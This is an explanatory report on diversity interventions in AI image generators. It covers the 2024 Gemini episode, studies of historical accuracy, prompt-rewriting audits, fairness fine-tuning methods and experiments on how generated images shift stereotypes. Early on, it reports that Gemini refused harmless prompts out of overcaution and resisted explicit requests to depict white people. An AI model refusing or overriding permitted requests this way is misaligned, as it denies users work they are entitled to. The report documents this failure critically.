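Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. On 21 February, users began sharing results that were plainly wrong. According to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024), the images included Black soldiers in Nazi uniform and Founding Fathers with a far wider range of skin tones than the real men had. Gizmodo reported a Black medieval British king and racially diverse Vikings, and Quartz described a female pope and a Black pope.

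Google acknowledged the inaccuracies that day and promised to fix them. On 22 February, it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) named two causes of the errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

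The first cause amounts to treating prompts that imply who should appear as if they left it open. According to Australian Academy of the Humanities commentary on the episode, users asked for German soldiers of 1943 to get pictures of Nazis. That prompt contains no word for race, and neither does "a firefighter", so a rule that only checks for missing demographic words will vary the people shown for both. To tell the two prompts apart, the software needs information about who served in the German army in 1943.

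Other prompts in the episode only partly determined what the person should look like. The Catholic Church ordains only men, so a picture of "a pope" should show a man, but his skin tone is more open. A former Google employee complained, in posts that Quartz quoted, that it was "embarrassingly hard" to make Gemini acknowledge white people, and shared its pictures of "a German woman" and "an Australian woman". Many German and Australian women aren't white, so a single picture of one who isn't white doesn't show an error. A long run of pictures without any white women would be an error, because most women in both countries are white.

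Users also complained that Gemini resisted drawing white people even when asked to. The second cause explains this, because the model's caution overrode an attribute stated in the prompt. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

Google identified which kinds of prompt went wrong but didn't disclose whether the "tuning" meant further training, written instructions or both.

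People interpreted the episode in opposite ways. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics such as Elon Musk called Google "woke". According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, conservative commentators saw the images as evidence that Google had been captured by an ideological agenda, was rewriting history and was discriminating against white people.

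Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before Google fired her, drew the opposite lesson in *Time*, blaming Google's "inexpert strategy" and arguing that better use of AI ethics would have avoided giving the far right ammunition. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, questioned the complaint's premise by asking whether there is any right way to generate fake images of Nazis.

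The images are better evidence of a careless rule than of a plan to rewrite history. Nobody who wanted to flatter minorities would depict them as Nazi soldiers, but a rule applied to every group of people would produce such images. The critics are still right on their other point, that somebody at Google decided a varied range of people should be the default. Whether that was the right aim is a separate question from whether Google carried it out well.

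Google wasn't alone. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator, Imagine, drew similar criticism for its racially diverse Founding Fathers.

### The factuality tax

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much an instruction to be diverse can reduce historical accuracy. They used GPT-4o to list historical events and groups of people who took part in them, then to label each group's race or gender from Wikipedia passages. The test has 756 entries, 600 for race and 156 for gender. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

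For each entry, the team asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to depict the faces of representative participants. They then repeated the request with an added instruction, either asking for people "from diverse gender / racial groups" or stating that anyone could have held the role regardless of gender, skin color or race. A program called FairFace sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

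One of their measures checks each possible group in turn:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / all possible groups

If only white people took part in an event and the image shows white and Black people, the image is right about six of the seven racial groups and scores 86%. These are DALL-E 3's results, averaged over the two diversity instructions:

| Prompt | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy |
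|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 70.7% |
| Diversity instruction and "Think step by step" | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| Diversity instruction and facts recalled by a language model | 63.5% | 79.2% |
| Diversity instruction and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 78.4% |

Wan and colleagues also counted how many more groups appeared in an image than really took part. They report that the instructions lowered accuracy by 11% and increased this excess by an average of 182%. That average combines a 57% increase for race, from about 1.3 extra groups per image to 2.1, with a 307% increase for gender, where the excess had been small to begin with.

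The gender result is less certain. For one of the two gender instructions, the published figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion are identical to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The other instruction also lowered DALL-E 3's gender accuracy, by 8.6 points, so the direction of the effect is probably correct.

DALL-E 3's results included extra racial groups before anyone asked for diversity, perhaps because FairFace misclassified some white faces as Latino or Middle Eastern. OpenAI's programming interface may also have rewritten the prompts to add variety, as it did with Kate's friends. If so, the test compared prompts containing one diversity instruction with prompts containing two.

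For race, the diversity instruction made the images more diverse in 54.7% of cases, and in more than a third of those, accuracy didn't fall. The test contains only historical groups, where such an instruction doesn't belong, so the results don't count against using one for a prompt like "a doctor".

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to add facts about who took part in the event to the image prompt, along with the diversity instruction. In one version, a language model supplies these facts from its training. In the other, it draws them from Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia version brought gender accuracy back to its original level and raised race accuracy above where it had started.

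That version had an advantage because the team used the same search method to find Wikipedia passages for both the remedy and the answer key. The version that relied on what the model had learned in training restored gender accuracy, but race accuracy ended slightly below where it started, on average.

Telling the model to "think step by step", without giving it any facts, recovered most of the lost accuracy on race but almost none on gender. In some cases the model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, then planned how to change this to follow the diversity instruction. It had the facts in those cases but no rule for whether accuracy or the diversity instruction should come first.

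### OpenAI's history test

Raghavan's post promised accuracy for both explicit requests and historical subjects, but didn't say which takes priority when they conflict. OpenAI set an order in March 2025, when it released image generation in GPT-4o. It puts the user's explicit request first and historical accuracy second, and wants variety only where neither settles a person's appearance. Someone who asks for a Black George Washington for a theatre poster should therefore get one.

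OpenAI tested the part of the rule that concerns history. It used prompts such as "The founding fathers", whose subjects should all share certain attributes, and calculated how often the people in the images had those attributes. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o scored 97%.

DALL-E 3 did much better here than in Wan and colleagues' test, but the two scores aren't comparable. Many of the historical groups in their test were mixed, and an image had to be right about seven racial groups at once, while each of OpenAI's prompts has one correct answer. OpenAI didn't publish the full list of prompts or say how many there were.

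A generator can also pass this test by making everybody a white man, since that gets the founding fathers right every time. But GPT-4o produced a wider range of people than DALL-E 3 in a test of prompts that left people's characteristics unspecified, and a stronger white male default can't explain an improvement on both tests. OpenAI says GPT-4o has saturated the evaluation, meaning that it scores too close to the maximum for the test to reveal much further progress.

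### Who can see the rewrite in 2026?

Prompt rewriting is now standard in the largest commercial services. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports that users typically can't switch it off. Developers who use a programming interface can see the rewritten prompts, but people who use the websites can't. The team had planned to include xAI's generator, but xAI withdrew developers' access to its revised prompts.

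Developers who use OpenAI's interface choose one language model to revise the prompt and a separate model to generate the image, so the same image model can receive different descriptions depending on which language model writes them.

Urman and colleagues compared what the rewriting adds for different countries. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", in English with no country named. They then made 31 more versions of each prompt, one for each combination of country and language, by adding the country and translating the prompt into a language spoken there. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025 and to Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in spring 2026.

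They first measured how far naming a country moved the rewritten text from the version with no country:

markedness = 1 − similarity between the two rewritten prompts

Prompts about the United States changed least in all three systems, with scores from 0.21 to 0.31, and prompts about the United Kingdom changed the next least. Prompts about Finland, written in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Translation could explain some of the gap between Finland and the United States, because the American prompts stayed in English, but the British prompts were also in English and still scored higher than the American ones.

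A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. The team therefore looked at which words the rewriting added. For Finland and Switzerland, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts, whatever the subject. The rewriting added snow and birch trees to Finnish prompts about politics and advertising, and pyramids and sphinxes to prompts for Egypt.

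Some of the additions change how people look. Rewritten prompts for Saudi Arabia often mentioned the thobe, a long robe, and those for Mexico mentioned sombreros. A user who asks for an office worker in Mexico could get one wearing a sombrero because the rewritten prompt added it.

To check that the rewriting caused the stereotypes, Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. They used English prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India. A vision-language model then described every picture. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only when the prompt had been rewritten. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. The rewriting added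 marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

This is good evidence that rewriting can introduce a stereotype that the image model wouldn't have produced by itself. The audit covers only four countries in full and only GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites. The team also didn't count gender or skin tone, so the audit doesn't show whether rewriting in 2026 still varies the people in underspecified prompts, as OpenAI's extracted rules once required.

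Automatic prompt rewriting hinders users who know exactly what they want. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 on that task. The article also cites a September 2025 complaint from an Adobe Firefly user who reported unwanted demographic mixtures in historical and sociological illustrations despite explicit instructions. A single complaint can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that overcorrection continued after the Gemini incident.

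### Does reasoning before drawing help?

OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 added a thinking mode in April 2026, so a model could possibly work out what a prompt leaves open before it draws anyone. The closest evidence comes from open models. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studied image generators that use a language model as their text encoder. The language model turns the user's prompt and a system prompt directly into numbers for the image generator, so there may be no rewritten text to inspect.

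The team generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts with eight models. They scored the mix of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance from 0 (an even split) to 1 (the greatest possible skew), leaving out any attribute the prompt stated. Images from the four models with language-model encoders were more skewed than images from the four without. The two groups of models also differ in many other ways, so the encoder may not be the cause.

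Removing the system prompt from the same model is a better test, and it had a small effect. The average score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5, another open model. The default system prompts seem to add a little skew to models that are already heavily skewed.

Park and colleagues then tried to use the system prompt as a correction. In their method, FairPro, the language model first reads the user's prompt and identifies the stereotypes that it might invite. It then writes a new system prompt for that one request, which keeps whatever the user specified and encourages variety in the rest. For "a female data engineer", the person stays a woman while her age and ethnicity can vary. These are the scores for plain occupational prompts such as "A botanist":

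| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro without the search for stereotypes | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made the images from both models, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, slightly more skewed. Reasoning about the particular prompt reduced the skew, and looking for stereotypes first reduced it further. Qwen-Image followed the prompts as closely as before, while SANA 1.5 followed them slightly less closely.

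Together with Wan and colleagues' results, this suggests that the benefit of reasoning depends on what the model reasons about. Asking the model in general terms to think step by step left gender accuracy almost unchanged, while having it look for stereotypes or check the historical record addressed the actual error. Neither team tested a commercial thinking mode, which may or may not do either of these things. Even with FairPro, both open models stayed much closer to the maximum skew than to an even split.

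## Can training change the default instead?

Prompt rewriting leaves the image model unchanged. Researchers have also altered the model's weights, or steered it during image generation, so that a plain prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" produces more varied people. Early methods made the gender balance in Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers much more even. The best methods of 2026 do the same for newer open models, though some combinations of race and gender stay rare.

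### Steering the picture as it forms

In *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), the researchers kept Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights and added a second kind of guidance. Ordinary guidance pushes each denoising step towards the prompt. Theirs also pushes it towards one kind of person and away from another:

1. The operator lists the subjects to correct, such as "firefighter", and sets a target mix, such as half women and half men.
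2. When a prompt contains a listed subject, the software picks a gender at random according to that mix.
3. If it picks "woman", each denoising step also moves the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person". If it picks "man", the software reverses the two directions.

The rest of the picture stays largely the same. The draw has to be random, because steering every firefighter towards "female person" would replace one skew with another.

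Friedrich and colleagues tested 150 occupations and counted a result as fair if women made up 46% to 54% of the people. The median male-leaning occupation and the median female-leaning one were both outside that range at first, but the extra guidance brought them inside it. Individual occupations still varied, and the guidance hardly worked for "dishwasher" because the word also names a machine. Instructions to show nonbinary people gave unreliable results.

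### Training towards target labels

A list of subjects doesn't help with an occupation that nobody thought to include. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations so that the correction would carry over to others:

1. Generate a batch of pictures from one prompt. Find the largest face in each and let a classifier estimate, for example, the probability that it shows a woman.
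2. Draw one target label per picture at random from the chosen mix.
3. Match the labels to the pictures so that the total change is as small as possible. Average over many such draws, give each picture its most likely label, and skip pictures whose label is too uncertain.
4. Adjust the model so that the classifier would assign those labels. Penalise other changes to the picture, and faces that don't resemble real ones.
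5. Repeat with new batches and prompts.

Suppose a batch shows eight men and two women, and the target is an even split. If the draw gives five labels of each kind, the two women keep the label "woman", and the three men the classifier scored as least clearly male get it too.

The team then tested 50 occupations that it had not used in training. For each one, it measured the gap between every pair of groups and averaged the gaps. The largest possible value depends on the number of groups, so the columns below have different scales:

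| Trained to balance | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| *Largest possible* | *1.00* | *0.50* | *0.25* |

A gender gap of 0.67 means a split of about 84% to 16%, and a gap of 0.16 means a split of 58% to 42%. Balancing gender alone did not reduce the racial imbalance, and balancing race alone left the gender imbalance the same or slightly worse.

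Balancing gender and race also made the people in the pictures younger. The share a classifier placed at roughly 40 or above fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. The team then added a target of 25% for older people and reached 24.8%. It set this target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by making the white women young and the Black men old.

Results improved less for prompts that didn't follow the training template. For 40 image captions such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the race gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

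Shen and colleagues mostly adjusted the text encoder, and they recommend doing so. When they adjusted the network that draws the picture, skin texture sometimes got worse. The classifier also labeled some faces as one gender when they looked like another to a person.

### Editing what a word means to the model

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, changed Stable Diffusion's weights by calculation, without further training. In layers called cross-attention, the model multiplies each word's embedding *c* by a matrix *W* to obtain the values that influence the picture. The researchers looked for a new matrix that minimises:

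Σ |*W* *c*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ|² (words to edit) + Σ |*W* *c*ⱼ − *W*_old *c*ⱼ|² (words to keep)

Here *v*ᵢ is the desired output for a word such as "doctor", made up of the old output plus adjustable amounts of the outputs for words such as "female" and "male". The second sum keeps a change to "doctor" from also changing other words, such as "teacher". This least-squares problem has a closed-form solution, a single formula that gives the best *W* in less than a minute.

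The formula doesn't say how much "female" to add, so the software finds the amount by trial:

1. Generate test pictures for each listed occupation and count the groups with CLIP.
2. If every share is within five percentage points of its target, move the occupation to the list of words to keep.
3. Otherwise, adjust the amounts and calculate *W* again.
4. Stop when no occupation is left to edit.

Across 35 occupations, the average gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.22. For doctors it fell from 0.78 to 0.20 and for teachers from 0.42 to 0.06. When Shen and colleagues used the same method with other occupations, prompts and classifiers, the gap fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. They don't isolate which of these differences explains the weaker result.

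Gandikota and colleagues judged the effect on race only by eye, because they considered automatic race labels too error-prone. They found that race and gender interact. Men appeared in 48 of 100 pictures of "a black person" and 96 of 100 pictures of "a native american person". A developer who adds more Native American people to a generator's output could therefore add mostly men.

Averages can also hide worse results for individual occupations. *RespoDiff* (2025), a later method for Stable Diffusion 1.4, reduced the gender deviation for CEOs from 0.92 to 0.19 but increased the racial deviation for cleaners from 0.10 to 0.16.

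### Balanced twice and still missing someone

Newer methods often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, present one called Fair-GRPO. For each prompt, it generates *N* pictures and classifies them by gender, age and race. A picture in a category that contains *n* of them earns:

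reward = log((*N* − *n*) / *n*)

If six of eight pictures show men, each picture of a woman gets a reward of log(6/2), or about 1.1, and each picture of a man gets −1.1. For race and age, which have more than two categories, the software shifts the rewards so that they are zero when the mix is even. It then adds the rewards for gender, race and age.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, variety for neutral prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is an even mix. For the most skewed prompts with loaded words such as "professional" or "poor", it rose from 0.37 to 0.56. Automatic measures of image quality barely changed.

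This reward counts each attribute separately, which leaves a gap. Take 120 hypothetical pictures of doctors:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Black | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Asian | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The pictures are evenly split by gender and by race, but none shows a Black woman. Fair-GRPO's gender and race rewards would be zero for every picture, so training would not push the model to add one.

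Some researchers use a fairness score that can reveal the problem if they apply it to combinations. With *D* groups and a share *p* for each, it is:

*F* = 1 − Σ |*p* − 1/*D*| / (2(1 − 1/*D*))

The doctors score a perfect 1 on gender and on race, but 0.6 on the six combinations. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that every combination appears. With ten combinations, a generator that omits one and divides its pictures evenly among the other nine still scores 0.89.

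### Rewarding the whole set

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score a set of pictures together. Their method, MultiMaxPO, works as follows:

1. Generate a group of pictures from one prompt.
2. Use CLIP to score how well each picture fits every category, such as "Asian woman".
3. Compare small sets of these pictures. In each set, only the best score for a category counts.
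4. Credit each picture for how much it raises those best scores, and train the model towards the pictures with the most credit.

The first Asian woman in a set adds much more than another white man does when the set already has one. If a category has probability *q*, the chance that it appears in a set of *k* pictures is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. In sets of ten, raising a category from 1% to 2% increases its chance of appearing from 9.6% to 18.3%. Raising another from 30% to 31% increases its chance by less than half a percentage point, so training favours the rarest groups.

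Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, returned to steering during sampling. They worked with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, which process words and image patches together in the same layers, so corrections designed for the older cross-attention layers don't transfer directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate pictures from two prompts that differ only in gender or race, using the same starting noise. Copy one layer's output from the second run into the first. If the first picture becomes much more like the second, that layer matters.
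2. For each of the four to six layers that matter most, learn a list of numbers (a steering vector) that shifts the model's internal state from one group towards another.
3. When a user requests a picture, add the vectors at those layers during the early part of denoising. How often the operator applies each vector sets the mix.

Both teams tested occupations that they hadn't used to develop their corrections, 200 for MultiMaxPO and 100 for FairFlow. The table gives fairness scores before and after:

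| Method and model | Gender | Race | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFlow, FLUX.1-dev | 0.08 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.49 | 0.14 → 0.56 |
| FairFlow, Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.11 → 0.60 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.49 |
| MultiMaxPO, FLUX.1-dev | – | 0.39 → 0.58 | 0.42 → 0.52 |
| MultiMaxPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.53 → 0.75 |

For gender, the score is twice the share of the rarer gender, so 0.60 means that share is about 30%. The two methods' scores aren't comparable because the studies used different classifiers, racial categories and prompts. The unaltered FLUX.1-dev scored 0.16 on race in one study and 0.39 in the other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues labelled faces with DeepFace, which often misses women, so their gender scores may be too low.

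MultiMaxPO left automatic scores for image quality and fit to the prompt roughly unchanged. FairFlow lowered the quality score from 0.75 to 0.67 when it balanced gender and race together in Stable Diffusion 3. The older Fair Diffusion did slightly better than FairFlow on gender in that model, at 0.65, but its quality score fell to 0.48.

FairFlow's choice of layers explains only part of its success. Steering at random layers of Stable Diffusion 3 still raised the gender score to 0.43 and the race score to 0.51.

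The scores also suggest more diversity than a user would see from a single prompt. After MultiMaxPO training for race, all five racial categories appeared in only 19% of the 16-picture sets from Stable Diffusion 3.5, up from 9%. If each category were equally likely in every picture, the figure would be 86%. The rarest combination of race and gender appeared in 23.8% of sets, up from 13.5%. If that combination were equally common across occupations, it would make up about 1.7% of pictures, up from 0.9%, compared with an even share of 10%.

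The choice of training prompts matters too. Training FLUX.1-dev on occupation prompts improved gender balance for occupations, but training it on neutral descriptions of people didn't, because the model's images for the two kinds of prompt lean towards opposite genders.

### Prompts that already settle who appears

An even mix is wrong for the prompt "the American founding fathers", and none of these results shows that a corrected model would still draw them accurately. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that their even target doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that an operator could adjust FairFlow's strength for fact-sensitive prompts, but none of the six questions in their evaluation tests this.

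Both teams did check for other side effects. MultiMaxPO didn't add people to any of 80 scenes without them, a mistake that early versions of DALL-E 3 made. On 200 everyday captions, FairFlow kept at least 94% of the original score for quality and fit to the prompt.

Fair Diffusion leaves a prompt alone unless it mentions a subject on its list, which gives historical prompts some protection. But "firefighters in London in 1900" would still match "firefighter". A change to the weights applies without checking the prompt against a list, so its effect on historical prompts depends on how far the training carries over to them. Developers would need to test this, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o and researchers did for diversity instructions.

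### Categories, classifiers and targets

Every method here starts from a list of categories, and people outside those categories can remain missing from the images. Shen and colleagues put white, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one group because their classifiers couldn't reliably tell them apart. A model could meet that group's target by drawing only white people. The five racial categories in Onoda and colleagues' tests leave out Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people. MultiMaxPO can't add a group that the original model never draws.

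Lists grow quickly once they include combinations. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), a method for FLUX.1-dev, uses a table of 14 vectors: two for gender, four for race and eight for their combinations. Adding three age groups would turn those eight combinations into 24, and adding two body sizes as well would make 48.

Developers also need a classifier, either to train the model or to check the result, and the model can inherit the classifier's blind spots. *Embedding Arithmetic* covers only men and women because no suitable detectors exist for other genders. Another risk is that a model learns only to score well on its classifier. Onoda and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the results with two other classifiers, and the gains held, but they didn't ask people to judge the pictures.

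Finally, somebody has to choose the target mix, because the algorithms can't. *FairGen* (2025) treats the definition of a fair distribution as out of scope and offers a way to reach whichever distribution the operator supplies. Friedrich and colleagues likewise note that a user could set a 70/30 split or copy a country's workforce statistics.

### OpenAI's training plan

In March 2025, OpenAI said it would develop better post-training corrections for GPT-4o's image generation "in the coming months", including more diverse examples in the training mix. It planned to judge progress on gender by how many prompts produce more than one gender and how evenly the genders are split. It eventually wants underspecified prompts to produce results suited to each user's location, which would require a different target for each place.

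The figures OpenAI released with this plan describe the model before the change, so they can't show whether it worked. Balestri's later audit can't show this either, because its prompts and classifier differed from OpenAI's. A direct comparison would require repeating OpenAI's original test on a later model.

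## Do these images affect how people judge one another?

Experiments partly support the idea that skewed default images change how people think about real doctors, nurses or job applicants. After people view a skewed set of pictures for a few minutes, their answers about who does a job tend to move towards what they have seen, by roughly six percentage points in two of the experiments. In a 2026 hiring experiment, people also rated real candidates lower after seeing very attractive generated faces. It is much less clear whether such effects last or add up over years of ordinary exposure.

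### Evidence from image search

Researchers first tested the claim on search engines, which also answer a word such as "chef" with pictures. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans what share of the workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image search results in which they had altered the share of women, then immediately asked the question again. On average, the second answers followed this equation, with every share written as a number from 0 to 1:

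new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the results

Someone who first answered 30% would be expected to answer 32% after seeing results with 10% women, and 38% after seeing results with 90% women. Given the margin of error, that six-point difference could be anywhere from about two points to nine. Kay and colleagues say the search results determine about 7% of a person's later opinion, which doesn't mean that estimates moved by seven points.

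The participants already knew a lot about these jobs, which may be why the pictures had only a modest influence. Actual workforce shares explained about 72% of the variation in their first estimates. In *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the University of Washington's news release about the research, Munson said the finding applied only to the short term.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared pictures with text. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to look up 22 occupations each, and 423 people finished the task. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation. Another searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated the gender they associated with each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

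People in the image group associated occupations with a gender 0.06 more strongly than people in either of the other two groups, regardless of which gender it was. This difference is small on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible association, but it was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. Reading about occupations made no measurable difference compared with reading about apples.

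Many of the uploaded descriptions left the worker's gender open, but pictures had more influence even when the text also showed a gender. People who uploaded a gendered picture later gave ratings with an average strength of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for people who uploaded a gendered description of the same occupations.

The participants chose their own pictures, so some may have picked ones that matched what they already believed. Because they were randomly assigned to groups, the experiment still shows that searching for pictures strengthened their associations, but not that the picture each person chose caused their rating.

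Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, only the image group still showed a stronger association than the control group. The team calls its implicit results suggestive because psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and because the scores varied more than the explicit ratings between this experiment and an earlier one with nearly the same design.

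Pictures may also change the age people expect a worker to be. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. They also ran a preregistered experiment with 459 people. According to DESIblitz, participants who saw pictures of women in a job guessed a lower average age for its workers than those who saw pictures of men. Participants also suggested younger ideal hiring ages for jobs dominated by women. Image generators could have the same effect, since Chakraborty and colleagues found that generated women look younger than generated men in nearly every job they tested.

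### Who looks like a financial manager?

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a similar test with generated pictures. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

The experiment's 100 participants first looked at photographs of six real people, one from each of six groups, and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times with different faces. Some participants then saw the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group saw abstract fractal patterns. Both groups then repeated the task.

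| Person chosen | Before generated managers | After | Change | Change after fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | −1.0 | +2.5 |

The choice of white men rose seven points more in the group that saw the managers than in the control group, though the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from about one point to 13. The control group's choices also shifted, with the largest shift towards Black women, so the smaller changes in the table mean little by themselves. Glickman and Sharot replicated the main effect in a second experiment with a slightly different task.

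Participants had to guess who was a financial manager, because nobody can tell a person's job from their face. After seeing dozens of pictures labelled as financial managers, some may have concluded that the researchers wanted them to pick similar faces. So the pictures changed participants' guesses, but may not have changed what they would believe about a manager they met.

### White chefs and bearded men

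*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) tested both skewed and varied pictures. Each participant saw six generated people, answered a few questions about each, such as apparent age and race, and then answered one general question. A baseline group saw no pictures and answered only the general question.

| Subject | Skewed set | Varied set | Final question |
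|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | All white | One person from each of six racial groups | What percentage in the US are white? |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | All men | Half men, half women | What percentage in the US are men? |
| Middle Eastern men | All bearded | Varying amounts of facial hair | What percentage have beards? |
| Middle Eastern women | All with covered heads | Half with covered heads | What percentage wear head coverings? |

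The team generated the skewed sets with Stable Diffusion XL and the varied sets with versions of it that they had retrained. On all four questions, people who saw the varied set gave lower percentages than the baseline group. People who saw the skewed set gave higher percentages, except on the question about white workers, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants may already have assumed that most chefs and journalists are white, which would leave less room for an increase.

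AlDahoul and colleagues plotted these changes but did not give numbers for them, so their sizes are hard to compare with the six-point shifts in the other experiments. The procedure also made the pictures unusually influential, because a participant who has just described the facial hair of six men will probably think of them when asked how many Middle Eastern men have beards.

A lower percentage isn't necessarily more accurate, although the team describes it as less biased. Only one of the six people in the varied set of journalists was white. If most American journalists are white, as most Americans are, seeing that set could lead someone with a correct estimate to guess too low. Whether a varied set corrects an exaggerated estimate or makes an accurate one worse depends on the job and on what the viewer believed beforehand.

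Labeling the pictures as AI-generated made no significant difference to participants' answers. Half of those who saw pictures read that AI had generated them, and the other half read that an artist had made them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged whether a group of faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad, and then saw the response of an AI system that answered "sad" too often. They picked up more of its bias when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was another person, perhaps because they expected an AI to be good at the task. A picture of a chef isn't an answer to a question, which may explain why the label had no significant effect on people who saw generated pictures of workers.

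### Rating real job candidates

A belief about who usually does a job is different from a decision about someone who has applied for it. Alvero and colleagues tested such decisions in a preregistered experiment with 570 American adults, who rated applicants for a job as a customer success associate:

1. Everyone rated the same four candidates.
2. The team assigned each participant at random to one of three versions of eight further profiles. The written qualifications were the same in each version, but the pictures were ordinary photographs, retouched copies of those photographs, or AI-generated faces.
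3. Among these eight profiles, participants also rated twelve other candidates with photographs of real people. These twelve were identical for everyone.

The main results are the ratings of the twelve real candidates:

| Faces on the other eight profiles | Sent to interview | Hireability | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
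| AI-generated | 72.5% | 0.15 points lower than with ordinary photographs | 0.17 points lower |

Participants who saw the generated faces sent about five fewer real candidates in every hundred to an interview. They rated profiles with generated faces as slightly more hireable and trustworthy than the same profiles with ordinary photographs, so they didn't seem to dislike the generated faces themselves. They sent 84.8% of the profiles with generated faces to an interview, compared with 82.5% of those with ordinary photographs, but this difference could be due to chance.

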